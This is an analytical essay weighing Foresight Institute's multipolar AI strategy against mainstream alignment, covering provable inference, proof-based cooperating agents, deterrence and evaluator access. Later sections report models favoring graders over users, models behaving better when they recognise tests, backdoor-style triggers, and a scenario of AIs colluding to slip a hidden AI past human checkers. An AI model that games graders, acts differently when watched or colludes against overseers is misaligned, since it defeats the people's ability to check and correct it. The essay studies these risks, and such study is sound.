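Computing on encrypted data is also still very slow. Fan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This took 366 seconds on a single high-end processor, which could process the same input unencrypted in a fraction of a second. Their system encrypts the user's prompt but not the model, which is the reverse of what Alice wants. It also only runs a finished model, and training one requires a vast number of such passes. *Gaming the Future* called large-scale use "prohibitively expensive", and that is still true of encrypted training.

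Secure hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. *Scaling Trust*, the thesis behind a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), recommends it for low-stakes dealings today. A protected chip can run Alice's network on Bob's data without revealing the network to Bob or the data to Alice, and a key hidden inside the chip lets it prove which software it is running. The guarantee is weaker because Alice and Bob both have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer.

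### Proving which model answered

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Bob is color-blind and Alice wants to prove to him that two balls have different colors, without telling him which color each one is. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

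Similar mathematics can show which AI model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a customer might pay for one model while a routing service secretly substitutes a cheaper one or an attacker alters the reply. To rule this out, the provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each reply with a proof that the committed model produced it.

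Anthropic built a prototype called FlashProve, which generates proofs for a model with about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure for the prototype's overhead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that covers more of each reply but does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
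|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof normally covers | One token | The whole reply |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111–500 MB |

Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is too much for casual conversation but trivial for a loan decision or a contract. Proving has also become much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier system needed 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B. Sable handles about 44 tokens a second with a model four times as large, although the two tests are not strictly comparable.

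Checks can take much less computation if users can accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. A user can verify the result in about 12 milliseconds.

The stronger proofs have gaps as well. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models usually make between possible next words, and it does not detect when a reply has been cut short. Sable works only with a simplified version of a model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In one test, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Solberg also estimates that a provider's secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Neither system checks whether an answer is true, so a false answer from the promised model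 could still have a valid proof.

### Checking a model without seeing it

The book proposes a related use for these tools. AI companies want to keep their models secret, but outsiders want to know whether the models are safe. Under the proposal, a company would test its model on its own computers and share only the results with evaluators. The book does not explain how evaluators would know whether the results were genuine, but proofs of this kind could help.

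1. The company publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The evaluators send test questions that the company has not seen.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answers, each with a proof that they came from the committed model.
4. The evaluators grade the answers and publish the result.
5. Customers receive replies with proofs tied to the same commitment, so the company cannot have one model pass the test and sell another.

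This arrangement prevents substitution, but it doesn't ensure that the tests are good. A model might behave well on every test question and badly when a customer uses a particular phrase. Evaluators with access to the weights could at least look for signs of this inside the model, but keeping the weights secret prevents that. The company also learns the questions in step 3 and can train its next model on them.

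The authors link the proposal to *regulatory markets*, a term they credit to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They describe interested parties agreeing on standards and holding one another to them, instead of a government enforcing rules. Hadfield's own proposal, published with Jack Clark in 2019, gives the government a much larger role. The government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy services from one of them. It can also withdraw the license of a regulator that is too lenient.

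That difference matters because companies that can choose their evaluators have a reason to choose the least demanding one, and companies that can refuse evaluation may do so. Customers could refuse to buy untested models, which fits the book's principle of voluntary cooperation. But this would not protect bystanders whom those models might harm, and they are the people who most need a regulator.

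### Agents that read each other's code

People can never be sure what someone else will do, but a program can inspect another program before dealing with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that this can produce cooperation even between strangers who meet only once. It uses a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, Alice's listed first.

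| | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice's agent gets one more point by defecting, whatever Bob's agent does. The same is true for Bob's agent, so both defect and get one point each. Tit for Tat avoids this outcome by punishing defectors in later rounds, but this game has no later rounds.

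Critch and colleagues analyze an agent called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two DUPOCs meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on forever. The researchers asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% expected both agents to give up and defect.

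In fact, both cooperate if their searches are long enough. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. The code shows that if there is a short enough proof that both agents will cooperate, each agent will find it and cooperate.
2. The statement "both agents will cooperate" would therefore be true if the agents could prove it.
3. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Critch had earlier extended the theorem to proofs of limited length.
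4. A proof that both agents will cooperate therefore exists. Both agents find it and get 2 points each.

DUPOC is also safe against defectors. No proof exists that a defector will cooperate, so DUPOC defects and gets 1 point instead of 0. How friendly a transparent agent seems is a poor guide to how it will behave. An agent that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect seems kinder than DUPOC, but it does worse against a copy of itself. By the same logic, the two copies prove that they will defect, and then do so.

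Another variant cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other agent's. Two of these agents also cooperate with each other, so assistants built this way could avoid the deadlock in Alice and Bob's exchange.

#### Why language models do not fit easily

Critch and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that only probably cooperate, so randomness is not the main obstacle. If each agent looks for proof that the other will cooperate with at least 90% probability, and cooperates 90% of the time when it finds one, both cooperate in at least 80% of games. They also argue that any highly general reasoner would have the abilities the theorem requires, such as reasoning about its own chains of inference and the resources they require.

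A language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to derive from them a short proof that the model will keep a promise. A complete record of the model's calculation could serve as a proof, but it would be enormous and would cover only one exact input. Sable can certify such a calculation compactly, but only after the model has answered. DUPOC would find no usable proof in advance, so it would defect even against a model that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues point out that opponents made of "spaghetti code" go unrewarded for this reason.

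Another difficulty is that the agents in the paper search for proofs by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which would take far too long in practice. The researchers suggested that existing proof software could search much faster, but left building a working version as an open problem.

A more practical design would enforce the promise outside the model. The model negotiates the deal, then a small program that both sides can read holds the money and carries out the terms. This resembles CaMeL, which also keeps important decisions in ordinary code. But the program can control only what passes through it, so it can guarantee a payment but can't guarantee that a model won't reveal information it already has.

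#### ARIA's test economy

ARIA is spending nearly £50 million to find out whether agents can make secure deals in practice. In its thesis, ARIA bets, much as Foresight does, that researchers can make progress on coordination separately from alignment, even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools and basic research.

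The program will also build an arena in the UK where AI agents run organizations in a small economy, trading with one another, operating machines and selling real products. ARIA planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027, so the arena has produced no results. The thesis leaves commitment devices, which let agents bind themselves to promises, to outside partners, although it acknowledges that some deals cannot happen without them. It also warns that agents that understand cryptography might use it to collude against people.

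### Do blockchains breed secure software?

Miller's hope that theft will weed out insecure cryptocurrency software has some merit, because a smart contract that has held a fortune in public view for years without being robbed has passed a harder test than most software faces.

But theft has not made the whole field secure. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $3.4 billion in thefts in 2025. In the largest, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the thieves tampered with the web page that staff used to approve transfers, and the staff unknowingly approved the theft. The attack did not depend on a flaw in a smart contract, and competition between contracts does little to fix weaknesses in the people and ordinary software around them.

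New contracts also have no record of withstanding attacks. In late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic gave ten AI models 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020, and the models together exploited 207 of them in simulations. The researchers also had two models search 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. The models found two flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694. One model's search cost $3,476, so an attacker would have roughly broken even. Models have improved greatly since then.

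That search cost only about $1.22 per contract, so careful developers can test a contract this way before anyone puts money in it, while attackers have to wait until it is public. Blockchains may therefore become a good place to develop secure programs, but mostly small ones that move money. The survival of these programs is little evidence about the security of a hospital's computers, which are far more complicated and hold no money whose theft would reveal a break-in.

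### What if AI breaks the cryptography?

Most cryptography has a weaker foundation than seL4's proof. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The main evidence for this is that skilled people have tried and failed, but a more intelligent attacker might succeed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two advances by researchers using Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. ARIA's thesis had predicted that AI able to make such discoveries would probably need "radically new approaches".

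In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running it and checking that it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies reported them to the US government but did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

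The findings do not affect the *post-quantum* standards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule. Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

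Green had argued in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that AI could hardly become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and attacks by AI would show which of the new ones deserve trust. But he made an exception for the possibility that AI solves all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

The tools for cooperation do not all depend on the same mathematical problems. Sable relies on hash functions, while the encryption that Fan and colleagues used relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, so one discovery would not necessarily break both. Most cryptocurrencies identify owners with elliptic-curve signatures, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Since the companies named no algorithms, the public cannot tell whether these signatures are affected.

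Switching to new algorithms also doesn't protect encrypted data that other people already have. If Alice sends Bob her encrypted network and someone breaks the encryption ten years later, Bob can decrypt the copy he kept. A secret that has to last for decades needs encryption that will withstand today's AI systems and every system that people build during those decades.

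## Why does the book prefer many AIs to one aligned AI?

Foresight Institute's online AI chapter argues for a world with thousands of weaker AIs rather than one dominant AI, though secure software and enforceable deals would be useful in either. It argues that even an attempt to build a benevolent dominant AI could start a war, and that nobody knows what goals such an AI should have. The argument, which does not assume that a dominant AI would be malicious, has ten steps.

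1. Several states have armed forces that could start a catastrophic war.
2. If one of them believes that a rival will soon be able to take over the world with AI, it has a reason to attack while it still can.
3. This reason depends on what the state believes, so it exists even if such an AI is impossible.
4. Therefore, a credible prospect of a singleton is dangerous before anyone has built one.
5. A singleton would shape the future according to its goals, so someone would have to choose good ones.
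6. People have never agreed on what is good, and human values may not suit the non-human minds that come later.
7. Therefore, nobody knows which goals to give a singleton.
8. Institutions already restrain powerful people and organizations with clashing goals, without settling whose goals are right.
9. The effort that would go into aligning a singleton could go into extending those institutions to AIs.
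10. Therefore, people should add many AIs to the existing system and keep each of them too weak to take over.

### Would a rival attack?

History gives mixed support to the claim that fear of a future weapon leads to war. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist, so a false belief can be enough. But from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from building a bomb. The Soviet Union had no means of striking the American program, and responded with spies and a program of its own. A state that fears a rival's AI could also copy it, steal it or negotiate. *Gaming the Future* shows that states would have a reason to attack, but not that this reason would usually outweigh the reasons for restraint.

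### Who would choose the singleton's goals?

*Gaming the Future* uses evolution to explain why an AI's goals are hard to predict. Evolution favored people who cared for their children because that care helped the children survive, but people now value it for its own sake. The authors expect AIs to come to value means for their own sake in the same way, and expect goals to multiply as the economy divides into more specialized tasks. They also worry that powerful AI will arrive before anyone has worked out what it should value.

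This does not rule out a singleton with modest goals. *Gaming the Future* assumes we know enough about values to recommend voluntary cooperation as a basic rule, so a developer could try to build an AI that enforces that rule and otherwise leaves people alone. A better objection to a singleton is that nobody could correct it if its developers made a mistake. If one AI among many has bad goals, the others may be able to resist it.

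Peterson and colleagues gave another reason in 2017. They expected knowledge of how to build AGI to spread rapidly, even if the first one stayed inside a perfectly secure box. A single aligned AI would therefore not remain the only one unless it or its owner stopped everyone else from building another.

### Can AIs restrain AIs?

The authors compare an economy's institutions to a computer kernel such as seL4, because both enforce a few simple rules among specialists that need not share knowledge or goals. They also suggest studying the US Constitution and federations such as Switzerland and the Dutch Republic.

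*Gaming the Future* quotes Drexler's suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems" to support the idea that AIs could restrain one another. Drexler's evidence was that institutions already control other institutions, and that memes, ideas that spread from person to person, control other memes. The book dates the quotation to 1988, but it comes from *Engines of Creation*, which the Foresight Institute's history dates to spring 1986. Drexler and Miller published their papers on software markets in 1988, which may explain the error.

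*Gaming the Future* also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI from *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015), an interview that Steven Levy published in the online magazine Backchannel when OpenAI launched. Levy asked whether sharing AI widely would also help a villain. In his answer, which Elektor Magazine reprints, Altman said that humanity can contain "Dr. Evil" because most people are good, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

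In Altman's argument, AIs protect people because most of them are good, so somebody has to give most of them good goals, or at least good owners. Drexler's argument relies on parties that check one another, which might work even if none of them is good. Only his argument supports a strategy that doesn't require agreement on goals.

But the institutions Drexler had in mind consist of people. The authors acknowledge that people feel shame when they break a rule and are bad at hiding their motives, and that much of civilization's stability depends on this. They call the prospect of agents that can fake without limit "frightening". *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post written mostly in reply to the book, describes the book as "very optimistic" about AIs being cooperative. Human history shows that agents of roughly similar ability can restrain one another, but it is much weaker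 evidence about agents far more capable than the people who set the rules.

### Six tools for one delivery

The chapter's practical method for dealing with AIs comes from *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (2017), by Miller and the economist Bill Tulloh. They ask why anyone who makes a request should expect the other party to carry it out. In economists' terms, the *principal* makes the request and the *agent* acts on it. The principal knows why the task matters and the agent knows how to do it, which saves both of them effort but also lets the agent hide incompetence or dishonesty. Economists mostly study agents that misbehave on purpose, while programmers mostly study software that fails by accident. Miller and Tulloh use the same six tools for both.

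Their main example is a package. Suppose Nina wants a courier to take a watch to her father.

| Tool | Nina and the courier | One program using another |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | She picks a courier with good ratings | Use code from a trusted developer |
| Inspect its internals | She cannot | Review or verify the code |
| Allow actions | She hands over the watch | Grant only the access needed |
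| Explain the request | She gives an address and instructions | Define a clear interface |
| Reward cooperation | She pays on delivery | Train with machine learning |
| Monitor effects | She tracks the package and gets a receipt | Test the program |

Miller and Tulloh leave inspection out of this example, so the other tools have to make up for its absence. They suggest only "Hope and pray?" for the delivery itself, which the courier controls.

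Nina limits the possible damage by giving the courier only the watch, but the courier can still lose or steal it. Payment on delivery discourages carelessness, because a courier who loses the watch earns nothing, but it may not prevent theft. Suppose the fee is $15, a thief could sell the watch for $150, and the courier expects to earn $2,000 from future customers but would lose all of it if Nina exposed the theft in a review. Stealing brings in $135 more than delivering, so it pays only if the chance of exposure is below 6.75%. Tracking raises that chance, and the ratings Nina used to select a courier put the courier's future earnings at risk.

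The tools stop working if the stakes are high enough. If the package contains diamonds worth $20,000, the courier profits from stealing them even if exposure is certain. Nina would need a harsher penalty, such as prison, or a courier with more to lose. An AI that could seize most of the world's wealth would be in a position similar to the courier's, because no amount of future business would be worth as much.

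Inspection and monitoring can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A reviewer may overlook a single-character mistake that makes a loop run one step too far, but a test will expose it. A dishonest programmer could write code that misbehaves only when it encounters the number 72,374,928. Tests will almost certainly miss this, but a reviewer is likely to wonder why the number is there.

Close inspection can miss flaws even in simple code. For a 2007 dissertation on voting machines, Ka-Ping Yee had reviewers, including Miller, search about 400 lines of code for three malicious bugs. None of them found all three. A large neural network is much harder to inspect, so anyone who delegates work to one depends more on limiting its access and monitoring it.

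### When would an AI's goals stop mattering?

The authors' strongest claim is that as long as AIs operate within a multipolar world where all dealings are voluntary, "we need not worry about their goal structure". They apply this to the drives to continue existing and to acquire resources, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects in any advanced AI. They do not consider an AI's drive to acquire resources a problem if it can get them only through voluntary cooperation.

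This is close to true by definition, because if no AI can force anyone to do anything, no AI's goals can lead it to use force. The hard part is creating and maintaining such a world, which requires at least five conditions.

| Condition | What the authors offer |
|---|---|
| AIs cannot break into other parties' computers | A detailed case for capabilities and proofs |
| AIs cannot overpower people physically | A proposal for defenses run by many parties who watch one another |
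| No AI or group of AIs outweighs the rest | Reasons to want this, and a hope that specialized systems will be more useful than a universal one |
| AIs cannot obtain consent by deception | An acknowledgment of the problem and a call for better tools |
| AIs gain more by trading with people than by doing without them | The principle of comparative advantage |

The book argues at length for the first two conditions but gives much less support for the other three. The most serious gap is deception. Someone who signs a contract because an AI lied about it has not been hacked or threatened, so neither secure software nor physical defenses would help. The AI's goals matter a great deal here because they determine whether it has a reason to lie.

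AIs' goals also affect whether the conditions last. People will use AIs to write secure software, operate physical defenses and monitor other AIs. An AI that wanted those protections to fail could do the work badly in ways that are hard to notice. A proof checker can reject a false proof about a program, but most of this work has no equivalent check. People would therefore need to worry about at least the goals of the AIs that maintain these protections.

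*AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends a similar remedy but gives more weight to AIs' goals. It uses game theory to argue that AIs and people with mismatched goals would compete strategically, as hostile nations do, and that this could lead to violence. It proposes giving AIs legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that both sides gain more from peace. On this account, voluntary cooperation is a response to the danger of bad goals, and the danger returns wherever an AI expects to gain more from conflict than from peace.

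### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from nearly the same fear of a first strike but propose a different policy. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control of superintelligence, a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centers. If every state expects this response, racing for dominance becomes less attractive. Like Foresight, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly on superintelligence, and they call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy".

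The two plans conflict over computer security. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, so *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) advises against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Foresight, however, wants software to be as resistant as possible. If AI companies secured their data centers long before everyone else secured their computers, rivals could not sabotage the leading project, but it could still attack them.

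#### Would the threat work?

Among MAIM's critics, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because stopping a program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage. For example, if success is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and a sabotaged project loses 10, racing is worthwhile unless rivals have at least a 91% chance of stopping the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down, since it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. MAIM is therefore a plausible way to gain time, but not a reliable deterrent.

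Other critics disagree about how quickly a leader could pull away. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. David Abecassis of MIRI worries instead that AIs improving AI without human help could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could become decisive, but say that most projections put the process at months to years. Nobody has observed this process, and MAIM works only if its speed falls in a fairly narrow range, fast enough that the leader becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack but slow enough that rivals can attack in time.

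According to Foresight's chapter, people must prevent an AI takeover from becoming "a plausible possibility", but that advice may have come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". For the first-strike argument to apply, governments need only believe such public statements.

### Does a multipolar world remove the fear?

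Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state must expect to gain, *V*\*, before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here, π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If π is 90%, a strike is worthwhile for any gain above about 122. If π is 10%, the gain must exceed 9,100.

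The paper's model of a race to AGI has no such protection, because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. Each side has a reason to rush, because waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely when the rival may cause one anyway.

The defenses Foresight proposes would in effect restore the ability to retaliate. If computers resist intrusion and many parties run physical defenses, a party that falls behind in AI can still hold out and seek help from others. This would lower an attacker's chance of success and make everyone less afraid of falling behind.

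But more parties mean more rivalries. Two parties form one pair, while ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a first strike each year, the chance of at least one strike would rise from 1% with two parties to about 36% with ten. To keep the total at 1%, each pair's risk would have to fall to about 1/45 of that.

With ten parties, the fear of a first strike could fall a lot, because attacking one of nine rivals would gain relatively little and might unite the other eight against the attacker. A large fall is much less likely if one party can pull ahead of all the others within months. The other nine would then have a reason to attack the leader, and the leader would have a reason to attack them first. A multipolar world therefore removes the fear only if it keeps anyone from gaining a sudden lead. Otherwise, it spreads the fear among more parties. The book's closing chapter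 adds that a race to consume the universe's resources could also provoke first strikes, and such a race could have many competitors.

Simulation games provide weak evidence that AI races are dangerous. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a scenario exercise about the future of AI. They conclude that races destabilize the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on cooperation between countries. Governments might be more cautious than the players, who risk nothing real.

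States could also try to make promises of restraint easier to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers automated defenses that would block their own operator from striking first. Such a system has to recognize a first strike, which is difficult, and each state has a reason to learn how to fool it. A narrower rule that keeps machines within a fixed area is easier to enforce because it depends only on a machine's location. A state could also arrange for its own AI systems or weapons to be locked or destroyed if it attacks first. But it might be able to train new AI systems without that restriction, and its rivals would again have a reason to fear them.

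## How does this strategy differ from mainstream alignment work?

Alignment researchers try to give AI systems good goals and then check whether they succeeded. Foresight wants to arrange the world so that an AI with bad goals can do little harm. The two sides disagree about which protection matters most, but their methods overlap. AI companies also restrict what their models can access, and Miller and Tulloh's six tools for dealing with an agent include inspecting its internals and rewarding cooperation.

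### What do alignment researchers do?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to behave well, starting with examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. To save human effort, another AI can make the comparisons by applying a written set of principles, or *constitution*. According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), developers now also grade the steps of a model's reasoning.

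In theory, a model corrected on enough varied examples will learn the disposition behind them and apply it in situations nobody anticipated. But it may learn to please the grader instead. Apollo Research tests AIs for deceptive behavior. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI, which found that models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on.

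*Interpretability* researchers study the calculations inside a model. They reason that a harmful goal should leave traces there, even if the model behaves well when people are watching. The work is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have tools to separate these concepts, but Tomašev and colleagues conclude that these tools cannot yet replace tests of behavior.

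Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it misbehaves when given the chance. The theory is that a model that would do harm in use will show signs of it in a realistic test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

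Outside assessors address a different problem. A company has reasons to judge its own models favorably, and it cannot publish all its evidence without helping competitors or criminals. In theory, trusted outsiders can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

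Such assessors can disagree with the companies they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. But readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

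OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with four outside groups. Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

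NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. For example, Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot breaks Altman's promise.

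### The two strategies compared

| | Mainstream alignment | Foresight's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What people must make safe | Each powerful model | The software, contracts and institutions around the models |
| Assumption about goals | Training can make them good enough | They will differ, and some will be bad |
| Where the safeguard sits | Mostly in the model and the company that trains it | Mostly outside the model, in limits on access and rivals that can resist |
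| What failure looks like | A model passes its tests but pursues something else | One party breaks in, deceives the others or outgrows them |
| Who must act | AI companies and their assessors | Everyone who runs important software, and many owners of rival AIs |
| What evidence would count | Good behavior in tests the model cannot recognize, and an understanding of its internals | Proofs about software, failed break-ins, and a lasting balance of power among AIs |

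Alignment has a practical advantage because few companies train the strongest models. If they find a method that works, they can apply it to products that millions of people use. Foresight's plan also depends on hospitals and factories, which are often slow to replace software. But alignment gives little protection against a developer who skips it or someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

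### A thousand purchasing agents

Suppose a supermarket chain puts 1,000 AI agents, all copies of one model, in charge of its purchasing. Each buys for one store and can spend $50,000 a month, so together they can spend $50 million a month.

An alignment researcher would want the developer to train the model to serve the chain, refuse bribes and report its own mistakes. The developer would test the model with simulated suppliers, some offering bribes, and assessors would check what the training actually rewarded.

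Suppose the training rewarded large discounts. One supplier lists a pallet of rice at $1,050 and sells it for $1,000, a discount of about 5%. Another lists the same rice at $1,500 and sells it for $1,100, a discount of about 27%. The agent chooses the second supplier, and the chain pays 10% too much. Because the agents are copies, all 1,000 make the same mistake. If every purchase goes this way, the chain wastes about $4.5 million of the $50 million it spends each month.

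Someone following Foresight's strategy would assume from the start that some agents will misbehave. Each agent would get a capability that only lets it spend its own budget with approved suppliers. A smart contract would hold each payment until the store confirmed delivery. If an attacker took over one agent, the chain could lose at most $50,000 that month.

These limits would not prevent the overpayment, because the rice arrives and the supplier is on the approved list. A competing agent that earns a fee for finding cheaper rice might expose the overpayment, unless its developer rewarded the same discounts.

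The chain could also divide its stores among five developers' models, with 200 agents per model. Suppose each model independently has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that puts all its agents' budgets at risk.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at risk from one flawed model | $50 million | $10 million |
| Chance that at least one model is flawed | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every model is flawed | 2% | About 1 in 300 million |
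| Average amount at risk | $1 million | $1 million |

Using five models makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw, but makes a total loss far less likely and leaves the average loss unchanged. Better training that cut each model's chance of a flaw to 1% would halve the average loss in both columns. Halving the agents' budgets would do the same, but the stores might then run out of food.

This is a good argument for having many AIs when the worst loss would be irreversible. A chain may survive several losses of $10 million but not one of $50 million, and humanity could not recover from extinction. But the benefit depends on the AIs having independent flaws, and they may share flaws because developers use similar data and training methods. The calculation also assumes that flawed agents do not work together.

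### Are many misaligned AIs safer than one?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that rewards and penalties cannot reliably control advanced AIs. These incentives work only while there is a balance of power, because no court or market can punish an AI that can overpower everyone else. If one AI improves quickly, that balance may never form. Even if it does, a later technological leap could let one party take over.

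Bostrom also objects that even if the balance lasts, an AI with an arbitrary goal will use whatever resources it controls for that goal. He compares this to a billionaire who endows a foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission. One such foundation would merely be wasteful, but if AIs with arbitrary goals came to control most of the economy, they could restrain one another perfectly and still leave little for people.

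In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that the AIs would have better options than restraining one another. He imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals. The AIs can reason about each other's code and make verifiable commitments to one another, but people cannot take part. He expects the AIs to cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. Critch and colleagues' proof-seeking agents show how such a bargain might work.

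Yudkowsky also explains how this could defeat a defensive system. Suppose one AI designs a machine, another checks the design on people's behalf, and neither cares about human interests. The designer hides a new AI in the machine that will divide the world between the designer and the checker. The checker can see this but people cannot, so it approves the design. Adding a third AI to watch the checker may only add another party to the bargain. People who rely on AIs to build and run their defenses therefore need at least some AIs they can trust.

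Foresight Institute concedes part of this point, warning in its AI chapter that AIs might "out-cooperate" humans because they are better at making binding commitments. Language models cannot yet prove how other models will behave, so Yudkowsky's scenario remains a prediction about much more capable systems. But copies of one model may not need proofs, since each can predict the others' behavior from its own. Tomašev and colleagues count this similarity as an advantage when agents work together, although it also makes the supermarket's 1,000 copies poor guards against one another.

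The objection is stronger for tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether a new machine is dangerous, than for proof checking, because a proof checker has no goals and another AI cannot offer it a share of anything. The objection also applies to mainstream alignment, in which AIs already grade other AIs' answers.
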